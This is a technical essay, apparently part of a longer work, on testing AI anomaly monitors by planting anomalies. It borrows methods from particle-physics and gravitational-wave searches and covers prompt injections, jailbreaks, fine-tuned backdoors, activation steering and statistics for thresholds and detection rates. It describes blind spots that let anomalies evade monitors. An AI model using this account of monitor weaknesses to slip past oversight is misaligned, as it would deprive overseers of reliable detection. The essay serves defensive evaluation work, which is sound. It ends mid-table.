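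A detection rate is hard to judge without a comparison, so Amram and colleagues recommend a floor and a ceiling. The floor is an *inclusive search*, the same search without any anomaly selection. A detector can easily fall below it, because every selection discards some signal. By the formula *d*/√*f*, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% has to catch more than 10% of the signal to be worth using.

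Amram and colleagues warn that even detectors with an AUROC of about 0.7 sometimes fail this comparison. For example, if the scores of signal and background follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 6% at 1% false alarms. The minimum detection rate is lower for an AI monitor whose alarms staff read one by one. It only has to beat the 1% of anomalies that staff could find by reading a random 1% of the requests.

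The ceiling is a supervised classifier trained on labelled examples of the planted signal. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test is more powerful than one based on the ratio of the data's probabilities under signal and background, provided both are fully specified. A good supervised classifier approximates this ratio. If the anomaly detector and the supervised classifier both miss the signal, the inputs probably contain too little information about it for a better anomaly detector to help.

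Besides the autoencoder and the three weakly supervised methods, the CMS search used a hybrid called QUAK, which receives simulated examples of possible signals as a rough guide. The analysts tested all five on about 20 benchmark signals, whose jets had between one and six prongs. The table shows a selection of these signals for a particle with a mass of 3,000 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV). The last column divides the weakest signal the inclusive search could rule out by the weakest the best anomaly method could rule out. A value of 2 means the anomaly method could rule out a signal half as strong, and a value below 1 means the inclusive search did better.

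| Prongs in the two jets | Mass of the lighter particles | Best anomaly method | Improvement over inclusive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 170 GeV (one particle) | Weak supervision | 0.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 GeV each | Weak supervision | 0.9 |
| 2 and 2 | 170 GeV each | Hybrid | 2.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 400 GeV each | Autoencoder | 4.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 400 GeV (one particle) | Weak supervision | 2.2 |
| 6 and 6 | 400 GeV each | Autoencoder | 7.1 |

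At this mass, at least one anomaly method beat the inclusive search for 15 of the 22 signals. At 5,000 GeV, where there is less background to remove, at least one did so for 10 of 21. The analysts also calculated how strong a signal would have to be for a 5σ discovery. For the six-prong signal, the required strength was 6.4 times lower with the best anomaly method than with the inclusive search.

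In most of the failures, at least one of the two jets looked ordinary. In the first row of the table, one jet comes from a single quark, like many background jets. In the second row, both jets have two prongs, but such light particles move so fast that the prongs nearly merge into one. Some methods make this worse by design. The autoencoder method, for example, scores an event by the less unusual of its two jets, so one strange jet isn't enough.

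Amram and colleagues found that the anomaly methods were also generally a factor of two or more behind supervised classifiers that used the same features. An earlier CMS search designed for one of the benchmark signals had set considerably stricter limits on that signal than the anomaly methods did. But a targeted search can do badly on signals it wasn't designed for. For example, a simple selection designed for two-prong jets was significantly worse than the inclusive search at finding a three-prong signal.

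All these signals were simulated, but the CMS analysts also tested their detectors on real data by treating a known particle, the top quark, as an anomaly. Pairs of fast top quarks made up less than 1% of the data but a dominant share of the events the detectors selected. Because top-quark pairs don't form a bump at one mass, the analysts had to change both the training and the final step of the search. The experiment is therefore evidence that the detectors work, but it doesn't test the whole search.

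### Familiar and unfamiliar signals

A detector may do better on signals its builders had in mind than on others, and *GWAK*, an anomaly detector for gravitational-wave data, allows a direct comparison. Raikman, Moreno and colleagues (2023) trained its five autoencoders on stretches of LIGO data lasting a twentieth of a second. Two learned plain noise and instrument glitches, and the other three learned black-hole mergers, low-frequency oscillations and high-frequency oscillations, on the idea that an unknown gravitational wave should at least loosely resemble a known one. GWAK compares each stretch of data with all five reconstructions, measures how well the two LIGO detectors agree, and uses a weighted sum of the results as its score.

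Raikman and colleagues then planted signals of the three types GWAK was trained on and of two others, supernovae and bursts of random noise. They set the threshold at one false alarm per year, using a year of time-shifted background, and drew an efficiency curve for each type. GWAK recovered mergers and oscillations at lower strengths than supernovae and noise bursts. The two unfamiliar types needed a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 to 25 for their average score to reach a level that background matches only once or twice a month.

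The gap is probably wider for signals that are completely new. Raikman and colleagues chose the weights in the final sum using labelled examples that included noise bursts and the same supernova model. They didn't train any autoencoder on either, but the finished detector had still learned from both.

They also replaced the weighted sum with a small network trained to recognise mergers. GWAK then detected more mergers, but its detection of every other type fell significantly. A supervised ceiling applies to one kind of anomaly at a time, and a detector that gets closer to it for one kind may get further from it for the others. Even a minor setting can favour some signals. Averaging the score over time worked best when the averaging period was about as long as the signal, but the length of an unknown signal isn't known in advance.

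### Why there is no single sensitivity

Better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. Amram and colleagues cite a proof by Janssen (2000), in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests*, that no statistical test can have power against every alternative. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real deviation. Every search for unspecified anomalies therefore has little or no power to detect some of them.

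The same result holds for a monitor that scores single items. Unless the threshold is so low that the monitor flags everything, some inputs score below it. Traffic made up of many copies of any one of these inputs would clearly differ from normal traffic, but its detection rate would be zero.

Which anomalies a detector misses depends partly on how its builder represents the data. Many detectors look for items in regions where ordinary data are sparse. Suppose a quantity *y* has the probability density *k*e^(−*ky*), so that values near zero are the most common. If the builder records *z* = √*y* instead, the density becomes 2*kz*e^(−*kz*²), which is zero at *z* = 0. The same items near zero now lie where the data are sparsest. The builder of an AI monitor makes a similar choice when deciding whether it should read text or activations, and from which layer. The ratio *p*sig/*p*bg doesn't have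 this problem, because a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor. This is one reason Amram and colleagues prefer weak supervision for collective anomalies when a suitable comparison sample exists.

Autoencoders are also biased towards detecting complicated anomalies. One trained only on ordinary jets can pick out jets produced by top quarks, which have more internal structure. But an autoencoder trained only on top-quark jets struggles to pick out ordinary jets, even though its training data contained none. A tester who planted only complicated anomalies would not notice this bias.

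As with gravitational-wave bursts, a single sensitivity figure would hide these differences, and it would also change with the choice of benchmarks. At 3,000 GeV, anomaly detection helped with 15 of the 22 CMS signals. If the analysts had added nine more signals of the one-ordinary-jet type, and anomaly detection had failed on them as it had on the others of that type, it would have helped with fewer than half, even with the same detector. A list of detection rates by anomaly family, including the families the detector missed, is more informative than an average. Running several different detectors can reduce the number of misses, which is why CMS used five, but each one adds false alarms.

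### Signals hidden until the detector is final

Builders can tune a detector to its benchmarks without training it on them. The companion paper to the CMS search explains that for one weakly supervised method, the analysts combined the two jets' scores in the way that worked most reliably across the benchmark signals. For another method, they chose a measure of jet structure because it performed best on the signals under study. The ATLAS analysts picked two of their jet features in the same way. These choices are sensible, but they make results on the same benchmarks somewhat optimistic, and nobody has measured by how much. The closest figure comes from the CMS hybrid method, whose sensitivity to a signal fell by about 30% when the analysts removed that signal from the examples that guide the method.

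Amram and colleagues propose holding back some validation signals until the detector is final and ready for the real data, and only then testing it on them. Ideally, an outside party would choose signals within the scope of the search and keep their nature secret from the analysts. Organisers of community challenges such as the LHC Olympics 2020 have already used hidden signals to evaluate anomaly detectors, but Amram and colleagues expect secrecy to be hard to achieve inside a large experiment.

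The test may be easier for the team behind an AI monitor, because someone outside the team could write several families of anomaly and hand them over only after the team had fixed the weights, features and threshold. Each family can serve as a hidden test only once. If the team changes the monitor because of the result, that family becomes an ordinary benchmark, and the next version needs new families.

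## Where can an anomaly be planted in an AI system?

The Kepler astronomers planted transits in the telescope's pixel data, before drift correction, because adding them afterward would have made the search look better than it was. An AI monitor's data also passes through stages. A request arrives as text, the model turns it into activations layer by layer, and the monitor computes a score. A tester can plant an anomaly in the text or add it directly to the activations. The tester can also change the model itself, by retraining it to compute its answers differently on certain inputs.

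### Planting in the input

At the online shop, a tester could insert a page of encoded text among the parcel questions, or hide an instruction to forward customer data in a document the model has to summarise. The tester knows the exact wording and position of the planted text, but not how the model will respond, and the model may not follow the hidden instruction. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether the anomaly is the planted instruction itself or the model following it. If it is the model following it, the tester has to check the model's response to every planted item.

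When an anomaly is planted in text, its strength is a property of that text, such as the share of a request that is encoded or the number of hidden sentences. This strength may not predict the effect on the model's activations well, because one odd word can change them more than an ordinary paragraph does. A curve of detection efficiency against text strength may therefore rise unevenly.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, planted prompt injections in 100 ordinary inputs for an email assistant and 100 for a coding assistant. They made three versions of each input: one clean, one with an added instruction to do some other task, and one with added malicious code. Their monitor flagged the malicious code in all of the emails, where any code looks out of place, and in 43% to 100% of the coding questions,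 depending on the model.

Planting an anomaly in the input tests more of the monitoring system than the other methods do, because the text passes through every layer of the model and every step of the scoring. But if real attacks arrive on web pages that an agent opens, a tester who pastes the attack straight into the prompt skips the software that fetches the page and strips its formatting. That software might have cut the attack in half. To include it in the test, the tester can put the attack on a test page and let the agent open it.

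The larger limitation is that people can only plant anomalies they can write down. Monitors are also supposed to catch malfunctions caused by inputs that may be unknown.

### Planting in the model

A tester can create a malfunction by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. One such malfunction is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The tester then puts the trigger in only some inputs.

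Johnston and colleagues installed milder "quirks" in two open language models. The models learned to answer as well as they could when a character such as Alice appeared in a question, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when a character such as Bob appeared. When the rule gives the right answer, as it sometimes does, nothing in the question or answer looks wrong. The anomaly is then only in how the model reached the answer, which a monitor of activations is supposed to detect.

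The tester knows which inputs contain the trigger and can measure how the answers change, but doesn't know what happens inside the model, so an alarm may have a trivial cause. The research group EleutherAI noticed this problem in its first set of quirky models, where every normal question named Alice and every quirky one named Bob. A detector could separate them perfectly by reacting to the name. The group then made up 16 names of each kind. The detector learned what was normal from questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test question, normal or quirky, now contained an unfamiliar name, and on some datasets the anomalies became harder to detect.

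Fine-tuning can also fail. Johnston and colleagues left out five combinations of model and dataset because the model hadn't learned to treat Bob's questions differently, so there was no anomaly to find. Min and colleagues had the opposite problem with two of their 56 backdoored models, at least one of which showed the backdoor behaviour on clean inputs too. Leaving out such models is reasonable but can change the result. On Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the monitor missed an average of 4.2% of backdoor inputs when the faulty model was excluded and 9.4% when it was included. A tester should therefore choose which models to exclude by looking only at their answers, before running the monitor.

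The strength of a quirk is the size of the change in behaviour. If a model follows Bob's rule on 90% of questions with the trigger and 5% of those without, the quirk's strength is 85 percentage points. The tester can try to produce weaker quirks by stopping the fine-tuning early. Johnston and colleagues found that stronger quirks were generally easier to detect.

This kind of test runs every stage from text to alarm, but in an altered copy of the model. Fine-tuning can also shift the activations for ordinary requests, so the tester has to reset the threshold using clean traffic run through the copy. The result then applies to the monitoring method, and only indirectly to the monitor in service. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner suggests an alternative that does not alter the model. The tester finds two mechanisms that an ordinary model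 already has, and treats one as normal and the other as the anomaly. However, it is difficult to establish which mechanism the model used for a given answer.

### Planting in the activations

The third method changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, instead of the text. Researchers call this *activation steering* when they use it to control a model's behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical procedure. The experimenters averaged the activations for examples that showed a certain behaviour, subtracted the average for examples that didn't, and scaled the result to length 1. While the model wrote its answer, they multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it at layer 40 for every token (a word or piece of a word). They also ran the model with the strength set to zero, to see whether the software itself changed the output.

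The tester knows the edit's exact direction, length, layer and position, but is much less certain what the edit represents. A vector might represent a request for malware, or it might not correspond to anything that ever happens in the model.

The strength of an added vector is easy to adjust, but the unit matters. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets it as a multiple of the average length of the model's activations, which is convenient for steering. Standard deviations make more sense for an anomaly detector. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A vector of length 1 is a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the first direction, which is too small for any detector to catch, but 10 standard deviations in the second.

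Planting a vector at a chosen layer skips more of the system than the other methods do, because the test doesn't involve anything before that layer. If the monitor reads the same layer, the test only checks the monitor's arithmetic. If it reads later layers, the vector at least has to pass through some of the model first.

The edit can also be unrealistically easy to detect. Min and colleagues' monitor scores the change in activations from each layer to the next. A vector added at one layer causes a sudden jump in that change, then mostly cancels out of the later differences because the model carries it forward. A real attack might build up gradually over many layers, without such a large jump at any of them.

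Late planting is still useful if the tester measures the effect of the steps it skips, as the gravitational-wave astronomers did for calibration. The tester can plant some anomalies as text, record how far and in which directions they move the activations, and then add vectors of that size and direction to the activations for other requests. If the monitor catches the text and the vectors at similar rates, vectors are an easy way to fill in the rest of the efficiency curve for that kind of anomaly.

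### Activations that no input could produce

A vector added by hand can put the model into a state that no text would put it in. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a strict version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so the number of possible prompts is too. Each prompt produces one set of activations, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points gives, with probability 1, a point that no prompt produces. This holds for random vectors and for differences between averages like the one above. Someone could choose a vector that turns one prompt's activations into another's at a single token, but with probability 1 the two would differ again at the next token.

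Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover text from activations in three small models. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. After they added a vector, it failed at the first token for every prompt.

An exact match is too strict a standard for testing a monitor, though, because the proof also applies to a vector far too small to affect any score. The planted activations need only be close to ones that a prompt could produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether they are.

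Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far edited activations were from natural ones. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and compared natural activations with each other as a baseline. The three common editing methods they tried all gave distances above this baseline.

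The baseline is essential because two samples from the same source never match exactly. Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. Two samples of 50,000 real activations each were 0.22 apart in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.60 apart in an 8-billion-parameter one. A distance of 2.60 would therefore be ordinary sampling noise in the larger model but a warning sign in the smaller one.

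Testers should compare a planted activation vector with activations from strange inputs as well as ordinary ones. A genuine attack may also produce activations far from those of an ordinary question, such as one about a parcel, so distance from normal traffic doesn't show that a planted vector is unrealistic. Testers have more reason to doubt that the vector is realistic if it is also far from the activations produced by encoded pages, injected documents and other odd text.

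Planted activations can have the same mean and covariance as real ones and still be distinguishable from them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) drew random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations in GPT-2, an early language model. Changing a real activation hardly affected the model's last layer until the change reached a certain size, when the effect rose sharply. This initial flat region was less pronounced around the random points. A tester could change a planted activation by increasing amounts and measure how soon the last layer responds.

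The more serious danger is that an edit activates a part of the model that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give a small example with activations of four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is zero for all four inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network classify the input as A. The experiment appears to have worked, but through a unit that no natural input had activated. A monitor that reads later layers might raise an alarm because of such a unit, and the tester would then count a detection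 that could never happen in normal use.

An edit to a model's activations can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway, and distance from natural activations at the edited layer doesn't reliably reveal this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed silent on every prompt in the benchmark, and because Liu and Chen could switch them off, they knew which of about 1.4 million edits depended on them. Among the edits that produced the expected answer on one of the two tasks, distance to the nearest natural activation identified those that had worked through a hidden pathway with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the misleading edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the sound ones did.

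Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They reran the model with every later neuron's activation held within its range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in only some of these cases.

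A tester can apply this check to a monitor by holding the later neurons within the range they show across inputs, including odd ones, and seeing whether the alarm still goes off. Even if it does, the planted vector may be unnatural in a way the check can't find. Dependence on out-of-range neurons may be uncommon, however. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on them. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one task, for edits that had to avoid the directions the model normally uses.

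Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a billion activations from ordinary web text, and it can be used to repair an edited activation. The model adds noise to the activation and then removes the noise, which moves the activation closer to natural ones while keeping much of the intended meaning. If a monitor catches far fewer vectors after this repair, the monitor may have been reacting to an artefact of the editing. But the repair could also have removed the anomaly itself, since the model learned what ordinary activations look like.

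### The Mahalanobis distance

How easily a detector catches a planted vector depends on how it measures distance. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation *x* is

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

where *μ* is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number, *D* is just the distance from the mean in standard deviations.

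When an anomaly involves several numbers, their correlation matters. Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both at an ordinary distance of 2.1 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 1.5 for the first point and 6.7 for the second, because the two numbers are rarely so far from their means in opposite directions.

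Using the full covariance matrix takes a lot of data. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the estimated matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than numbers. Min and colleagues had 200 clean examples. Within each layer, they used the diagonal version, which divides each number by its standard deviation and ignores correlations. They used a covariance matrix only to combine the scores of the 28 to 48 layers. In the example above, the diagonal version gives both points a distance of 2.1, so it doesn't show what is odd about the second.

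### What it costs not to know the direction

An idealised example shows how the detection rate depends on strength. Suppose normal activations consist of 100 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector knows this distribution exactly. The figures in this example come from an original calculation, not an experiment.

For a normal input, *D*² is the sum of 100 squared bell-curve values, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. *D*² then has a mean of 100 and exceeds 135.8 in 1% of cases, so a threshold of 135.8 gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

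If the tester now adds a vector with a length of *δ* standard deviations, *D*² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with a mean of 100 + *δ*². Only the vector's length matters, because every direction is alike here. A shift of 5 standard deviations raises the mean of *D*² to 125, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses most of the planted items.

If the direction is known, a detector can measure the activation along it alone and ignore the variation in the other 99 directions. It raises an alarm above 2.33 standard deviations, which also gives a 1% false alarm rate. Each column of detection rates is one detector's efficiency curve.

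| Planted shift (standard deviations) | Caught, direction unknown | Caught, direction known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 75% |
| 4 | 11% | 95% |
| 5 | 26% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 7.1 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The detector that isn't given the direction needs a shift of 7.1 to catch about three quarters of the anomalies, compared with 3 for the one that is. A tester would find the two detectors almost equally good after planting only shifts of 10, but might conclude that the first was useless after planting only shifts of 3.

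The general detector becomes less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows, because the random variation in *D*² increases while the planted shift still adds the same *δ*². With 4,096 independent dimensions, it catches a shift of 5 only 2% of the time and a shift of 14.6 half the time. This is one reason to compress activations before scoring them, although compression can discard the direction of the anomaly.

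Knowing the direction helps only if the anomaly lies roughly along it. The general detector catches 26% of shifts of size 5 at either angle considered here. If the shift is at 60 degrees to the expected direction, the second detector catches 57%. At a right angle it catches 1%, which is its false-alarm rate. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle, so a detector built for one anomaly would usually miss an unrelated one.

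Real detectors do worse than the ideal one in at least one respect, because they have to estimate what is normal from limited data. In their backdoor tests, Min and colleagues used 200 examples and aimed for a 10% false alarm rate, but the averages were 12.5% to 15.7%. Real activations also don't follow bell curves exactly, so the table can't replace an actual test.

### A protocol for planting

The basic test from the start leaves open what to plant. The following steps fill that in.

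1. **Choose the insertion point.** Plant in the input whenever someone can write the anomaly down, since this skips the least. Use a fine-tuned model for changes in how the model computes. Use added vectors to trace the efficiency curve, after comparing them with activations from real text.

2. **Give every anomaly a matched control.** A control is the same edit without the anomalous content. If the monitor flags 75% of encoded pages and 70% of harmless pages of the same length, it is mostly reacting to length.

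| Insertion point | Planted anomaly | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A document with a hidden instruction | The same document with a harmless sentence of equal length in the same place |
| Model | The trigger, given to the fine-tuned model | An equally unusual word given to the fine-tuned model; the trigger given to the original model |
| Activations | A vector with a chosen meaning | A vector of zero strength; a random vector of the same Mahalanobis length |

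Controls can greatly change what a result means. Min and colleagues tested *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get a model to break its rules, and used harmful requests in plain words as a control. One type, based on a role-play template, set off the alarm at least 92% of the time on all four models. The control set it off 27% of the time on Llama-3-8B, so the special wording made a large difference on that model. On Qwen2.5-14B the control set it off 92% of the time, so most of those alarms may have come from the harmful content. Min and colleagues also found that the monitor wasn't just giving longer inputs higher scores in the prompt-injection test.

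The random vector in the last row is informative only if the monitor reads a layer after the edited one, because at the edited layer an ideal Mahalanobis detector would catch both vectors equally often, regardless of what they represent.

3. **Plant at several strengths.** The range should run from zero to a strength at which the monitor catches nearly everything. The tester should fix the strengths before seeing any scores, so that nobody can later pick the one that looks best.

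4. **Use several families.** They should differ in cause as well as in wording. Min and colleagues found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb the early layers of a model most, prompt injections the middle ones, and backdoors layers that vary by model but mostly lie in the later half. A monitor that read only the early layers might do well on a test made up entirely of jailbreaks and miss most backdoors.

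5. **Keep one family out of all tuning.** This family plays the part of the hidden signals in particle physics, so new examples of a familiar anomaly don't count. The new names in the quirky-model experiments show whether a detector depends on particular words, but the quirk behind them is the same. EleutherAI also planned to keep its Llama models aside for testing methods it had developed on Mistral, which would show whether the methods carry over to another model. For a held-out family at the shop, the team could tune the monitor on encoded text and prompt injections and then test it on a model fine-tuned to misquote the refund policy whenever a customer mentions a certain town. The detection rate for that family should appear separately in the results.

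## How many planted anomalies does a reliable estimate need?

After choosing the insertion points, controls and families, a tester still has to decide how many clean requests and planted anomalies to run. The clean requests determine the threshold, and the planted anomalies determine the detection rate at that threshold. If there are too few of either, another tester could repeat the test on the same monitor and get a very different result.

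### Certifying the threshold

At the shop, the tester set the threshold so that 100 of 10,000 clean requests, or 1%, scored above it. Across all the shop's traffic, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold is about as likely to be slightly over 1% as slightly under. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%.

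An operator with a firm limit on false alarms therefore needs a stricter threshold. Gao uses a standard method: sort the clean scores from highest to lowest and use one of them as the threshold. The method also limits how far down the list that score can be.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the tester picks the highest clean score. Let *c* be the score that exactly 5% of all clean traffic exceeds. The chosen threshold is too low only if every score in the sample lies below *c*. Each independent clean request has a 95% chance of doing so, and for *m* requests the chance is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident, the tester needs

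0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is 59 clean requests, because the chance of a bad threshold is 5.1% with 58 and 4.8% with 59. For other limits, the minimum is 29 at 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Below the minimum, even the highest score in the sample is too uncertain, and the only setting that meets the guarantee is one that never raises an alarm. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent clean units, so he set no threshold and didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

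A larger sample lets the tester choose a lower score. If the threshold is the *r*th highest of *m* clean scores, it is too low when fewer than *r* of them exceed *c*. For a limit *α*, the probability of this is

P(threshold too low) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) *α*ʲ (1 − *α*)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *m*. The tester uses the largest *r* that keeps this probability at or below 5%. With 10,000 clean requests and a 1% limit, the shop's tester could let 83 of them exceed the threshold, instead of 100. Tied scores don't break the guarantee, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold.

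Fifty-nine clean requests are enough for a guarantee but too few to measure detection well. The highest of 59 scores varies a lot from sample to sample and is usually much higher than it needs to be. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, whose scores for clean requests and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, it would catch 75% of anomalies. The table's ranges cover 95% of the clean samples a tester might draw.

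| Clean requests | Number allowed above the threshold | True false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.04% to 6.1% | 16% to 78% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 47% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 2.8% to 5.2% | 66% to 76% |

With 59 clean requests, luck could make this monitor look almost useless or fairly good. Planting more anomalies wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the detection rate at a badly placed threshold.

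The guarantee also requires that the clean requests are independent, that they come from the same population as later traffic, and that the detector didn't train on them. Independence fails if many requests come from the same customer, and the sample then gives less information than the same number of independent requests. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that this loss depends on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, which the correlation between their scores may not reveal. Noonan scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. Within a paragraph, the scores had a correlation of about zero, but whether they exceeded the cutoff for the top 10% had a correlation of 0.064. The loss also varies with the threshold. In one collection of documents, about 1,000 rows gave as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating the median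 and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The shop's tester can avoid the problem by using one request per customer.

### The margin of error on the detection rate

Once the threshold is fixed, each planted anomaly either raises an alarm or doesn't. If the anomalies are independent, the number caught follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, contains the detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. If the monitor catches *x* of *n* anomalies, the limits of the 95% interval, *p*L and *p*U, satisfy

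P(*x* or more caught, if the true rate is *p*L) = 2.5%

P(*x* or fewer caught, if the true rate is *p*U) = 2.5%

Solving these equations usually takes a computer, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives simple formulas for the two extremes. If the monitor catches every planted anomaly, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*), and if it catches none, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

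| Result | Detection rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 caught | 75% | 68.4% to 80.8% |
| 59 of 59 caught | 100% | 93.9% to 100% |
| 0 of 38 caught | 0% | 0% to 9.3% |

The last row shows the result of Gao's agent experiment. The monitor may well catch a few percent of such cases, but it almost certainly catches fewer than 20%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of planted anomalies. For 150 of 200 it gives 69% to 81%, which is close to the exact interval. For the other two results its width is zero, which would wrongly imply that a monitor that missed all 38 anomalies could never catch one. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. According to Thulin, it is wider than the best approximate intervals by about 1/*n*, or half a percentage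 point for 200 anomalies.

A perfect score gives little information about rare misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests in which a model produces no harmful outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to a monitor that misses nothing. Suppose a monitor misses either 1% or 0.5% of some kind of anomaly. The chance of catching 59 out of 59 is 55% in the first case and 74% in the second, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. By Kaur's formula, it takes 138 anomalies without a miss to halve the odds of the higher miss rate relative to the lower one, and 458 to cut them tenfold. For miss rates ten times lower, these numbers are about ten times higher.

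### Many variants of a few templates

Testers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each. The shop's tester might write ten hidden instructions and place each in 20 documents. If the monitor catches an instruction in one document, it will probably catch it in others too, so these 200 anomalies give a less precise estimate of the catch rate than 200 unrelated ones would.

The within-template correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results are. It is the share of the variation that lies between templates, as opposed to within them. At zero, variants of one template are no more alike than variants of different templates, and at 1 the monitor catches either all the variants of a template or none. With *v* variants per template, the variance of the estimated detection rate grows by the *design effect*:

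design effect = 1 + (*v* − 1)*ρ*

For 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 anomalies therefore give as much information as 200/6.7, or about 30, independent ones. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the width of the interval grows by the square root of the design effect, which here is about 2.6. If the monitor catches 150 of the 200, the interval is roughly 56% to 89%, rather than the 68% to 81% it would be if all 200 were independent.

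A correlation of 0.3 is within the range found in other AI studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies the people that language models mention in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, the correlation was about 0.9 among questions based on the same rule, and each rule had about 45 questions. Accounting for this widened the margin of error for a model that gets 75% right from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither paper tested a monitor, so a tester should estimate the correlation from a pilot run. The estimate should use alarms rather than scores, for the reason Noonan gives.

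Adding more variants of each template doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that a group of correlated judgments, however large, is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent ones. With a correlation *ρ* of 0.3, a template is worth at most 3.3 independent anomalies. If the shop's tester generated 1,000 variants of each template instead of 20, the total would rise from 200 anomalies to 10,000, but they would be worth only 33 independent ones instead of 30. If the tester instead wrote 100 templates and made two variants of each, the 200 anomalies would be worth 154.

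Clustering is less of a problem when the tester compares two monitors on the same planted items, because a template that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In Gao's experiment with high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the detection rate by 26 points at the 5% setting. The 95% interval was wide, at 15 to 43 points, but well above zero.

### Steps, tasks and repeated attempts

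All these counts assume that the tester has chosen an alarm unit, such as a single step or a whole task. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on each step of an agent's task, and the steps are independent, a harmless task of *n* steps has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of raising at least one false alarm.

| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
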